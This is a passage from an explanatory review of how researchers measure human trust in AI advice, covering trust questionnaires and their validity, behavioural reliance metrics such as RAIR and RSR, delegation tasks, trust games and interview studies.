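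Participants also bring expectations from the better systems they use every day, so following a faulty one in an experiment doesn't show that they trust AI too much in general. To help judge whether they do, experimenters could collect real mistakes from a leading model and mix them with its correct answers, so that mistakes make up, for example, 2%, 10% or 50% of the advice. If participants followed a larger share of the wrong advice when mistakes were rarer, researchers could estimate how far results from experiments with error-prone AI apply to better systems.

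## What do trust questionnaires measure?

After giving participants something to lose and a reason to expect good advice, an experimenter still has to find out whether they trust the advice. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires.

### How a scale works

A trust questionnaire, also called a scale, contains several statements that participants rate, for example from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The most widely used trust scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general, has 12 statements, or items. Some are positive, such as "The system is reliable", and others are negative, such as "I am wary of the system". Jian and colleagues reverse the negative ratings, so that a 2 for wariness becomes a 6, and then average all 12 ratings.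 Averaging reduces the effect of a participant misreading an item or interpreting it oddly, because such errors tend to cancel out.

A scale is reliable if it gives consistent results. Researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between pairs of items, r. In its simplest form,

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Twelve items with an average correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of 0.92, and researchers generally consider anything above 0.8 good. But a high alpha doesn't prove that the items all measure the same thing. If six items measure one attitude and six measure another, with correlations of 0.7 within each group and 0.3 between the groups, alpha is still 0.92.

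Researchers use factor analysis to detect groups of items that people answer in similar ways. They attribute each group to an underlying influence, or factor. In a confirmatory factor analysis, they propose the groups beforehand and calculate how well those groups account for the answers.

A scale is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Questions about how attractive an interface looks could form a reliable scale without measuring trust. Researchers test validity by checking whether scores correlate with related scales, don't correlate with unrelated ones, and fall when a system performs badly.

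### What the items ask about

Many trust scales draw on Mayer and colleagues' three qualities of ability, benevolence and integrity. McKnight and colleagues adapted these to technology as functionality, helpfulness and reliability. Choung and colleagues combined both sets in a scale for AI, and *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* (2025) reprints some of its items. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) presents a scale for people who consult AI about their symptoms. The table sorts items from these scales and from two others reprinted in Vereschak and colleagues' supplementary materials.

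| Item | Scale | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident in the system." | Jian and colleagues | Positive expectations |
| "I believe the AI's advice will help me make good health decisions." | Kopka and colleagues | Positive expectations |
| "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice." | Kopka and colleagues | Willingness to be vulnerable |
| "I would feel safe to cross roads in front of FAVs" (fully autonomous vehicles) | Deb and colleagues | Willingness to be vulnerable |
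| "When I am uncertain about a decision I believe the system rather than myself." | Madsen and Gregor | Willingness to be vulnerable |
| "I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs." | Jian and colleagues | Distrust |
| "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks." | Kopka and colleagues | Distrust |
| "The system is reliable." | Jian and colleagues | Perceived trustworthiness |
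| "Smart (AI) technology cares about our well-being." | Choung and colleagues, after Mayer | Perceived trustworthiness |
| "Smart (AI) technology is competent in its area of expertise." | Choung and colleagues, after McKnight | Perceived trustworthiness |

The categories overlap, since someone who calls a system reliable probably expects good advice from it. But none of the 12 items in Jian and colleagues' scale is about whether the respondent would expose herself to the system's mistakes, although Vereschak and colleagues consider that the scale covers both vulnerability and positive expectations. The closest item to vulnerability is the statement that the system's actions will have "a harmful or injurious outcome", which does not specify who would be harmed.

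Kopka and colleagues object that most existing scales measure perceived trustworthiness rather than trust. They also object that general scales, including the trust scale for explainable AI by Hoffman and colleagues (2023), ignore the particular use of a system. Their own items therefore concern a specific piece of advice and how the respondent feels about following it. They avoided Mayer and colleagues' theory because they consider it mostly about trustworthiness. Their criticism is fair for scales that measure only the theory's three qualities, but Mayer and colleagues treated those qualities as causes of trust and defined trust separately.

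### How researchers choose and alter questionnaires

Vereschak and colleagues found 21 questionnaires in 32 papers. Jian and colleagues' scale appeared in 11 of the papers, and six questionnaires had no stated source. One questionnaire originally measured how people see celebrities who endorse products, and includes word pairs such as "Elegant-Plain". Eight questionnaires focused mainly on positive expectations and eight mainly on vulnerability. Vereschak and colleagues recommend established questionnaires that cover both, such as those by Mayer and McKnight.

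Nineteen of the 32 papers altered the original questionnaire. Eight dropped questions, and eight did not report what they had changed. None of the papers tested whether the altered version still measured the same thing. Only 14 reported any statistics on how well their questionnaire had worked, though the survey gives the total for this count as 34, not 32.

Replacing "the system" with "the AI" in a trust questionnaire seems fairly harmless, since Scharowski and colleagues did this to Jian and colleagues' scale and still found it reliable. But dropping questions can change what a scale measures. If a researcher keeps only the items about reliability and competence, the scale measures perceived performance rather than trust.

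### One dimension or two?

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension because the two correlated at about −0.95 in their data. Spain and colleagues later found two separate factors in the same scale. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* points out that if there are two factors, reverse-scoring the distrust items and averaging them with the rest mixes two measurements.

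Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on AI with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle, and filled in the scale after each. The system worked well in one video and failed in the other. The failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing vehicle approached a crossing without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian.

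They then compared a one-factor model with a two-factor model. The table shows three measures of how well each fitted the answers.

| Measure of fit | One factor | Two factors | Standard for a good fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | 0.157 | 0.103 | Below 0.06 |
| SRMR | 0.085 | 0.051 | 0.08 or lower |
| CFI | 0.887 | 0.952 | 0.95 or higher |

A two-factor model fitted better on every measure, though its RMSEA still missed the standard. Both sets of items were reliable, with an alpha of 0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust. Scores on both also changed when the chatbot failed. Average trust was 4.6 for the good chatbot and 2.0 for the bad one, while average distrust was 2.3 for the good chatbot and 4.8 for the bad one.

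Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, much weaker than Jian and colleagues' figure. Even this probably overstates how closely they are linked, because a failing system both lowers trust and raises distrust. Among people who watched the same video, the correlation was only about −0.46, calculated from the published averages and spreads. Positive feelings also correlated more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17).

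The main objection to treating trust and distrust as separate attitudes is that all the trust items are worded positively and all the distrust items negatively. People sometimes misread negative statements or answer them carelessly, which can produce a second factor even if there is only one attitude. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think theory justifies the distinction.

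Later studies have not solved this problem. Kopka and colleagues gave their scale to 385 people in the UK and also found that two factors fitted better than one, although the factors correlated at −0.84. Their distrust items are also worded negatively, and one about feeling "uncomfortable" with following the advice is nearly the reverse of a trust item. A better test would include trust items with negative wording, such as "The system is not reliable", and distrust items with positive wording, such as "The system has nothing to hide". The case for two attitudes would be much stronger if the trust and distrust items still formed separate groups, but if the items grouped by positive and negative wording instead, the second factor would be an artefact.

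In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) also found two factors in two studies with 270 people each, but kept the single overall score. They argue that the scale's high internal consistency (alpha) suggests the items measure something similar. This is weak support, because a scale with two distinct groups of items can also have a high alpha.

It is safer to report trust and distrust scores separately. A newcomer with no opinion of a system might answer "not at all" to all 12 of Jian and colleagues' items. After the experimenter reverses the five negative items, her overall score is 3.5. Someone who averages 3.5 on the trust items and 4.5 on the distrust items also scores 3.5 overall, although he has serious doubts about the system and she has none. Separate scores would show this difference whether or not trust and distrust are separate attitudes.

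Other scales divide trust differently. Choung and colleagues found one factor for competence and another, "human-like trust", that combined benevolence and integrity. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) also rejected a three-factor version. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) separates a cognitive component from an emotional one, and a pilot study for *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) suggested three factors. The results differ partly because the scales use different items. Factor analysis can only group the items that researchers wrote, so a scale with no items about vulnerability will never produce a vulnerability factor.

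### Short scales and single questions

Jian and colleagues' scale has twelve items, too many to ask after every decision, so McGrath and colleagues shortened it to three, choosing items that correlated strongly with the rest of the scale and with people's intention to use the system. Respondents report how confident they are in the assistant, how reliable it seems and how far they can trust it.

One test of the short version used stories about an assistant that recommends phone plans. Participants gave the assistant an average of 5.2 if it had previously found them a good plan and 2.7 if it had left them stuck with a bad one. On the full scale, the averages were 5.1 and 3.5. Scores on the short version were also lower for a dishonest assistant, although none of the items mentions integrity. The average was 2.9 when the assistant had put sponsored plans first without saying so, compared with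 5.3 for an honest assistant. When respondents answer a general question about trust, they seem to consider whatever matters in the story. However, the score doesn't show why trust fell, and because the short version has no negative items, it can't measure distrust separately.

Kopka and colleagues kept both trust and distrust in their short form, with two items for each. Each score correlated at 0.96 with the corresponding score on the full scale.

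Many researchers measure trust with a single question; Vereschak and colleagues counted 24 papers that did. A single question is quick, but researchers can't check the answers against other items, and its wording has to capture the whole concept. For instance, *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) uses the label "general trust" for a question that asks participants to rate how trustworthy their adviser is from 1 to 100, which measures perceived trustworthiness.

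Single questions may work better than their reputation suggests. The three items in McGrath and colleagues' short scale had an alpha of 0.97, which implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between them. If each pair correlated equally, any one item would correlate at 0.97 with the average of all three, so asking the other two would add little. But participants answered the items together, which may have made their answers more alike. *Can We Assess Attitudes toward AI with Single Items?* found moderate to large correlations between single questions and longer scales in two German-speaking samples, though for attitudes towards AI in general rather than trust. McGrath and colleagues have announced a validation of a single question about trust.

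### Trust or confidence?

People can rate their willingness to be vulnerable when they have nothing at stake. Suppose two loan officers both give 6 out of 7 to "I would feel comfortable following the system's advice", but one is judging invented applicants for a flat fee and the other will be held responsible for her loans. Their scores don't distinguish the first officer's confidence from the second's trust.

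The usual tests of a scale can't reveal this difference, because they examine how answers relate to one another and to other measures. The items could be equally reliable and form the same factors in both situations. The main validation studies have also tested these scales on people with little or nothing to lose. Scharowski and colleagues' participants watched videos for a flat payment, McGrath and colleagues' participants read stories, and Kopka and colleagues' participants imagined being a patient in one of 27 written cases. These studies show that the scales can distinguish good systems from bad ones, but not how people answer when a mistake would hurt them.

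Scharowski and colleagues asked viewers how risky each video seemed, from 0 to 100. The vehicle averaged 64 and the chatbot 27, yet average trust differed by only about 0.2 points out of 7. The viewers were safe in both cases, so their own vulnerability never changed, and the small difference in trust doesn't show that the trust scale ignores risk.

Defenders of questionnaires can reply that trust is an attitude, and that the most direct way to learn about an attitude is to ask. Scharowski (2024), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, describes trust as a psychological construct that nobody can observe and that researchers typically measure with questionnaires. Behaviour is less direct evidence of trust, since many other things affect it. If participants had nothing to lose, neither a questionnaire nor a behavioural measure could make up for the missing stakes, and the experimenter should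 change the experiment. But on Mayer and colleagues' view, even an answer about an imagined loss may reflect real trust.

This reply is a convincing defence of asking people, but it doesn't show whether a particular score expresses trust. A question about perceived risk would help if it concerned the respondent's own situation. Scharowski and colleagues asked about the scenario in the video, and McGrath and colleagues ran a pilot study to confirm that people saw some risk in their stories. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) includes perceived risk as one of four factors in its scale.

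A general question about risk also mixes how bad a failure would be with how likely it is. In Scharowski and colleagues' study, the vehicle's average risk rating rose from 39 when it drove well to 89 when it failed, although hitting a pedestrian would be just as bad in both cases. Much of that rise probably reflects lower expectations of the vehicle, which the trust and distrust items already measure.

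Experimenters could separate vulnerability from expectations by asking participants how much worse off they would be if they followed wrong advice, and then how likely the advice is to be wrong. A high trust score is better evidence of trust when participants report a loss they would mind than when they report none. But participants might exaggerate how much they would mind losing 10 cents, and the questions might make them more cautious. To check whether the questions affect caution, an experimenter could ask a random half of the participants about risk before they rate their trust and the other half afterwards, then compare the trust scores.

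## What does following AI advice reveal about trust?

A questionnaire records what people say about a system, but they may not know how they would act when it mattered, so many experimenters also record what participants do with the advice. Miller calls a rating "perceived trust" and a choice to rely on the system "demonstrated trust". In Lee and See's sequence, however, behaviour comes two steps after the attitude, so other influences can intervene. Even without those influences, the same decisions can suggest very different conclusions depending on how researchers count them.

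### Twenty decisions, counted six ways

Suppose the loan officer judges 20 applications. She first decides alone whether to approve each one, then sees the AI system's recommendation and decides again. When the recommendation matches her first decision, she always keeps that decision.

| | Applications | System right | First answer right | Switches to the system's answer | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
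| They agree at first | 8 | 7 | 7 | – | 7 |
| They disagree and the system is right | 8 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| They disagree and the officer is right | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 15 (75%) | 11 (55%) | 9 | 14 (70%) |

The next table lists the usual behavioural measures. The last two, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023).

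| Measure | Formula | Result | What a researcher might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 17/20 = 85% | She does nearly everything the system recommends |
| Switch rate | Changes to the system's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 9/12 = 75% | She usually gives way, but not always |
| Over-reliance | Wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice | 4/5 = 80% | She is gullible |
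| Under-reliance | Correct advice rejected ÷ all correct advice | 2/15 = 13% | She makes good use of the system |
| RAIR | Wrong first answers corrected ÷ cases where only the system was right | 6/8 = 0.75 | She accepts most corrections |
| RSR | Correct first answers kept ÷ cases where only she was right | 1/4 = 0.25 | She gives up her own good judgement |

Her accuracy is just as ambiguous. The advice raised it from 55% to 70%, but she would have reached 75% by accepting every recommendation.

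The agreement rate is high partly because she and the system often had the same idea. If her first answers match the system's on a share m of the applications, and she switches on a share s of the rest, then

agreement rate = m + (1 − m) × s.

Here that is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85. A colleague whose first answers matched the system's on 17 applications and who never changed her mind would also score 85%, although the advice influenced none of her decisions.

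Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where a person and the system initially agree, because when the officer's first judgment, the system's advice and her final decision are all the same, nobody can tell whether she relied on the system or on herself. But this also leaves out cases where the system's agreement may have affected her decision. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI system's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. The officer and the system were both wrong about one application, and she might have caught her mistake if the system hadn't confirmed it.

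Even measures with the same name can differ. The formula for over-reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* counts only switches from a correct answer to a wrong one and divides them by the number of initial disagreements. By that formula, the officer's over-reliance is 3/12, or 25%, instead of 80%. Readers can't compare two figures for over-reliance without knowing what each was divided by.

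### Can she tell good advice from bad?

The officer switched in three quarters of the cases where the system was right and in three quarters of those where it was wrong. She would have got the same result, on average, by switching at random in three quarters of all disagreements. Anyone who switches at the same rate s whether the system is right or wrong has an RAIR of s and an RSR of 1 − s, so the two ratios add up to 1. If they add up to more than 1, the person accepts good advice more readily than bad. The officer's ratios add up to 1, so her improvement came entirely from the system being right twice as often as she was when they disagreed.

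*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) interprets a low RAIR as under-reliance and a low RSR as over-reliance. That would make the officer over-reliant, which seems fair if she could have spotted the system's mistakes. But Schemmer and colleagues point out that some errors are random, with no pattern that a person could learn to recognise. If all the errors are random, she will do best by always following either her own judgement or the system, whichever is right more often. If that is the system, her RSR will be zero even though she has made the best possible use of it.

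The ratios can also rest on very few decisions. The officer's RSR comes from four applications, and one different choice would have doubled it to 0.5. The 95% confidence interval for one success in four runs from about 1% to 81%. If she had never been right when the system was wrong, her RSR would be undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero.

Some studies combine everything into one figure for appropriate reliance, the share of decisions in which a person follows correct advice or rejects wrong advice. On a yes-or-no task this is simply final accuracy. It can rise even when people become no better at judging advice. If the advice is right a share a of the time, and people start to follow an extra share d of it regardless of whether it is right, their appropriate reliance rises by

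d × (2a − 1).

With advice that is right 75% of the time, following 10 percentage points more of it raises the figure by 5 points.

Something like this may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

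In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples had a higher RAIR than those whose explanations only showed which features mattered, but a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to switch to the AI's advice, even when the advice was wrong.

### Advice about numbers

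Switching is all or nothing, but people can also follow advice part of the way when they estimate a number. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|.

If the officer first puts an applicant's risk of default at 20%, the system says 40%, and she settles on 35%, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice and 1 means that she adopted it. (The formula appears upside down in the appendix to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.)

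The formula doesn't work when the officer's first estimate equals the advice, because it then divides by zero. It also ignores direction. If she reacted to the system's 40% by lowering her estimate from 20% to 10%, perhaps because she thought the system always exaggerated, her weight of advice would be 0.5. Without the absolute-value signs it would be −0.5, which describes her reaction better.

### Which measures do researchers use?

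*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review from April 2026, examined 22 papers whose experiments measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. Ten used RAIR and nine used RSR, so one paper reported how often participants accepted good corrections but not how often they resisted bad ones. Without the second figure, a high RAIR could mean that participants accepted everything.

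The review sorts the papers into three views of appropriate reliance. Ten take the traditional view, which compares only the advice with the final decision. Another ten take Schemmer and colleagues' view, which also requires an answer given before the person sees the advice. The remaining two follow Cabitza and colleagues, who ask whether the technology dominates people's decisions, for better or worse.

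These views have different names for the same decision. When the officer and the system make the same mistake and she keeps her answer, this is over-reliance in the traditional view and "detrimental reliance" in the dominance view, while Schemmer and colleagues leave the case out. When she correctly switches to the system's answer, this is appropriate reliance in the traditional view but "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view, a label that would seem contradictory to a reader who knew only the traditional view.

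The review found no consistent pattern in attempts to improve reliance. Seven studies showed positive effects, five showed negative effects and six showed no clear effect. Some of this disagreement may be because the studies measured different things. Seven of the 22 studies also simulated the AI system instead of using a real one.

The reviewers excluded papers that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the more detailed measures are probably rarer in research as a whole than among the papers counted here. All the measures of appropriate reliance need a known correct answer. The review notes that generative AI often produces output with no fixed right answer, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* makes the same point about personal and moral advice. If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave her job, a researcher can record whether the advice changed her mind but can't calculate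 an RAIR.

### When the advice appears

The workflow determines which of these measures an experimenter can calculate.

| Workflow | What the experimenter can measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Advice appears at once | Agreement, over-reliance and under-reliance | What the participant would have decided alone |
| Advice appears after a first answer | The same, plus switching, RAIR, RSR and weight of advice | How the participant would have used the advice without first committing to an answer |
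| Advice appears on request | Advice-seeking, and the use of advice that participants request | How the participant would have treated advice she never saw |

People can look more compliant than they are when advice is optional. Suppose the officer asks for advice on only the five hardest of 20 applications and follows it each time. She followed 100% of the advice she saw, but she saw advice for only a quarter of her decisions. An experimenter who reports only the first figure would miss the 15 applications she decided on her own.

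Participants gave a first answer in 20 of the 22 papers in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, compared with 14 of the 83 in Vereschak and colleagues' survey. Researchers need the first answer to calculate RAIR and RSR, but asking for it may change how people use the advice. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 298 crowdworkers, who imagined working in a university's student support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. They saw each student's grades and background, and a prediction from a simulated AI system that was wrong about four of the 15.

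About half the participants saw the prediction immediately, and the rest gave their own answer before seeing it. Within each group, about half also saw which three facts about the student had supposedly mattered most to the prediction. Nobody learned during the task whether a decision was right.

Spillner and colleagues found that participants who had given a first answer were more likely to end up agreeing with the system when it was wrong, with odds about 1.6 times as high. Earlier research had suggested the opposite, that giving a first answer makes people think for themselves and so reduces over-reliance. Spillner and colleagues suggest that these participants were more open to the system's suggestion after taking time over their own answer. They didn't test that explanation, and the result rests on four system mistakes, which were the same for every participant.

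The workflow also changed how explanations affected reported trust. Among participants who gave an answer before seeing the prediction, average trust was 3.34 out of 5 with explanations and 3.20 without. Among those who saw the prediction immediately, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. These differences are small but in opposite directions, so testing only one workflow could have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

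The earlier studies also disagree about the effect of having people answer before they see the AI's advice. Spillner and colleagues cite one experiment in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI system less often after giving their own answer, and another in which the same step reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Different tasks and participants may explain the disagreement. Giving a first answer can itself influence people, so results from this workflow may not apply to a bank where officers see the software's recommendation as soon as they open a file.

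Experimenters can avoid the problem by having a separate, randomly chosen group judge the same cases without AI. If 40% of that group's answers match the system's, compared with 85% in a group that sees the advice immediately, the advice has probably raised agreement by 45 percentage points. This comparison measures the advice's average influence without asking anyone to commit to an answer first, but it can't show which people changed their minds.

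### Choosing before seeing the answer

A participant who sees a recommendation can check it before accepting it, so she has little need to trust the system. Experimenters can prevent this by asking her to decide whether to delegate a case to the system before she sees its answer.

Miller traces this approach to a 2016 experiment by a different Miller, David Miller, and his colleagues. They named it after the "trust fall", in which a person closes her eyes and falls backwards for others to catch her. In the version for machines, participants first watch or use a system to learn what it can do. Then, for each new problem, they choose whether to rely on the system's answer or solve the problem themselves.

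Huber and colleagues had participants get to know agents of differing quality and then choose which one should do each task. If an explanation works, participants who saw it should choose the better agent more often. Hussein and colleagues let participants choose between a system and themselves, and gave them a trust questionnaire at intervals. With both the choices and the questionnaire answers, researchers can estimate how much of a system's effect on reliance comes through reported trust and how much comes in other ways.

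Miller contrasts delegation with a measure by Schmidt and Biessmann that uses only agreement. It divides how much information a participant's answers give about the system's answers by how much they give about the correct ones, and a score above 1 is meant to indicate too much trust. Miller objects that agreeing with a system is not the same as relying on it, and the loan officer's 20 decisions support his objection. If approvals and refusals are equally common and mistakes are evenly spread, the answers she gave before seeing any advice would score about 4, which would indicate far too much trust. The score is high because the formula also counts frequent disagreement as information, and because her own answers give so little information about the correct ones.

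Delegating a decision to an AI system is closer to trusting it than accepting its advice is, because the participant commits to an answer she can't inspect. For this to involve trust, she must still have something to lose if the answer is wrong. Her choice also depends on her self-confidence, since by the earlier payoff calculation she should delegate whenever she thinks the system is right more often than she is.

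People may also delegate to save work or, as Irlenbusch (2026) notes in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, to avoid responsibility. Irlenbusch treats delegation, taking advice and paying for advice as proxies for trust, but holds that they are informative only when considered alongside participants' incentives and information. The same applies to refusals, since some people reject AI on principle, for instance because they think a person should make certain decisions.

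Researchers could reduce some of these problems by making delegation take as much effort as working alone, and by asking participants beforehand how many cases they and the system would each get right. If two people give the same estimates and face the same work, but only one delegates, their choices are more likely to differ because one is more willing to be vulnerable.

### Trust games

Economists have long studied trust between people by giving them real money to risk. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes a version in which a participant receives $5 and can keep it or pass it to a stranger. If she passes it on, it grows to $20, and the stranger either returns $10 or keeps everything. The game makes her vulnerable by design, because she can lose her $5 and the outcome depends on the stranger's choice.

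A participant who cares only about her average earnings should hand over $5 when she thinks the chance of getting $10 back is above 50%. Someone who dislikes risk would want better odds. Dunning and colleagues asked participants to estimate this chance and to say what chance of winning they would require to bet $5 on a lottery that paid $10.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate that the stranger would return money | 45% | 59% |
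| Average chance required to bet on the lottery | 62% | 75% |
| Participants whose own answers justified passing on the money | 30% | 30% |
| Participants who passed it on | 64% | 56% |
| Strangers who returned money | 79% | 90% |

About twice as many people handed over the money as their own expectations and attitude to risk would justify. So people can hand over money, the behaviour the trust game is named for, without the positive expectations that most definitions of trust require.

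Dunning and colleagues attribute the extra trust to a social norm. In their account, people feel that they ought to trust, and that keeping the money would insult the stranger's character. Altruism could also explain the gap, since passing on the money makes the stranger better off whatever he does next. To test this, the researchers offered participants a coin flip in which a win would also earn another person $10. Participants were no more willing to bet than when they alone could win, which counts against altruism as the main explanation.

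Betrayal aversion works in the opposite direction, making people more reluctant to take a risk when a loss would come from another person's choice instead of bad luck. Someone who would accept a lottery with a 60% chance of winning might refuse to depend on a stranger who is 60% likely to be honest, because being cheated hurts more than losing a bet. Since Dunning and colleagues' participants took more risk with strangers than with lotteries, any betrayal aversion in those experiments must have been weaker than the norm that encouraged trust. Researchers can't separate these influences from a single decision to pass on or keep the money.

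If an AI system took the stranger's place, participants could hardly enrich it out of kindness or insult it by keeping their money, although they might feel generous or hostile towards the company behind it. They might not feel betrayed by it either. A player who risks more money on a person than on a program may therefore be following a norm of politeness rather than trusting the person more. The game also tests whether players think the stranger is willing to return the money, which is easy to do, whereas a loan officer using AI advice mainly needs to know whether the system is competent. An experimenter could bring the game closer to advice by letting participants bet on the system's next answer and comparing this with a lottery that had the same chance of success.

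### Do people who report more trust follow more advice?

If following advice reveals trust, people who report more trust should usually follow more advice. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found a moderate correlation of 0.425 between reported trust and following advice. Their 208 crowdworkers each read eight claims, such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, they saw an AI system's verdict, its certainty, and two documents they could open, then chose "Use AI prediction" or "Do more research". Afterwards, they filled in a trust questionnaire. Participants used the prediction 73% of the time when it was correct and 36% of the time when it was wrong.

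A correlation of 0.425 means that trust scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often participants used the predictions. But the paper reports that trust correlated negatively with agreement with the AI within each of its three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35), and doesn't explain the discrepancy. Negative correlations within groups can coexist with a positive one overall if the groups have very different averages, but these groups did not differ significantly in either trust or reliance. One set of figures is therefore probably wrong, perhaps because a variable was coded in reverse.

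Other results in the paper support the positive correlation. Participants with higher trust scores consulted the documents less (r = −0.29), and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Even so, the correlation of 0.425 is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants received a flat £4.50 and had nothing to lose, so their scores measured confidence at most. Choosing "Do more research" is also not quite a rejection, since a person could think the system was probably right but want to make sure.

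Spillner and colleagues found a weaker link between reported trust and reliance. Trust correlated at 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation in each. Participants who felt they knew more about the subject reported more trust but didn't rely on the system more. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), around 40% of participants changed a decision from approval to rejection after talking to a chatbot. Trust in the chatbot's competence was the only dimension of trust that predicted reliance, and only weakly (a standardised effect of 0.209).

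Spillner and colleagues conclude that reported trust and reliance are distinct. The definitions support this, but a weak correlation between the two doesn't prove it, because 15 decisions only roughly measure how readily someone follows advice. If every participant had the same 73% chance of agreeing with the system on each case, luck alone would give their agreement rates a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, or somewhat less if some cases attracted more agreement than others. The actual standard deviation was 12.5 points, so luck could explain much of the variation between participants.

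Much of the difference between participants may therefore have been due to chance, which no questionnaire could predict. If only a third of the variation reflected lasting differences between people, a true correlation of 0.43 would appear as 0.25, even with a perfect questionnaire. Experimenters could check this by collecting more decisions. Sixty would halve the spread due to chance. If the correlation remained at 0.25, the case for a weak link would be much stronger.

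Both studies measured trust after the task, so it is also unclear whether trust led people to agree with the system or the reverse. Spillner and colleagues suggest that some people may report more trust because the system's predictions matched their own first impressions. Those people would also agree with the system often, so trust and agreement would correlate even if trust didn't affect their decisions.

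### Reliance without trust

*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* makes the clearest recent claim that people's reliance on AI can differ from their trust in it. The study interviewed only eight students, all computer science graduate students, who trusted AI less than they trusted their teachers but used it more. They compared pairs of explanations about electrical engineering, some written by people and some by AI, and talked about where they usually went for help. Their accounts suggest that they relied on AI because it was available, a cause that questionnaires about trust would miss. One student, who called AI "terrible at math", said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

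People may also use a system to save effort, as Warren and colleagues saw when they tried out their experiment. They first asked whether each claim was true and set no time limit, and participants often read the documents and ignored the AI system. The researchers then asked whether participants would use the AI's prediction and gave them five minutes per claim. The next two participants paid more attention to the system, although it was no more trustworthy than before. Checking everything had become harder, and the question was now about the AI.

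Low self-confidence can have a similar effect. An officer who thinks a system is barely better than guessing may still follow it because she thinks her own judgment is no better than a guess. People with high self-confidence may trust a system but not rely on it. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) cites an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues in which participants who considered themselves very familiar with a task reported more trust in an intelligent assistant but relied on it less.

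Habit is harder to detect because it may begin with trust. After accepting 200 good recommendations, the officer may click "approve" on the next one without reading it. If she later hears that the system has become less accurate, she may trust it less but keep clicking "approve" for a while. Her behaviour would then reflect her earlier trust. An experiment with one short session is unlikely to produce such a habit, so it can't show how much people's reliance on AI at work is due to habit.

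Experimenters can test these explanations by changing the circumstances while keeping the system the same. They could give students a teacher who answers anonymously at any hour, give officers a summary that makes each application quicker to check, or tell participants how accurate their own answers have been. If people then follow the system less but rate it as highly as before, their earlier reliance came partly from something other than trust.

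## What is at stake besides money and correct answers?

In most of the experiments described so far, participants can lose a little money, time or pride, and the advice is either right or wrong. A loan officer might also have to explain a bad decision to her manager, or feel guilty about refusing someone who needed the money. The applicant may have more to lose than she does, although he never sees the advice.

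In *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) studied how people outside the laboratory think about trust in AI. They interviewed seven practitioners, who develop AI systems or manage their development, and seven decision subjects. Five of the subjects had applied for jobs, one for a loan and one for access to services. The researchers did not interview users, such as the loan officer, because earlier work had focused on them.

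### What the interviewees could lose

The interviewers asked everyone to define trust in AI in their own words. The answers resembled definitions in the research literature, since both groups mentioned risk and positive expectations. Some practitioners also distinguished trust from behaviour, and one pointed out that people may follow a recommendation because they have "no other solutions".

The interviewees differed from most experimenters in what they thought a person could lose. Four decision subjects mentioned health, three mentioned financial security, and one practitioner mentioned responsibility. The loan applicant talked about the dating app Tinder and the feeling that "the algorithm says that I am ugly". Another practitioner explained such differences by saying that "not everyone has the same priorities".

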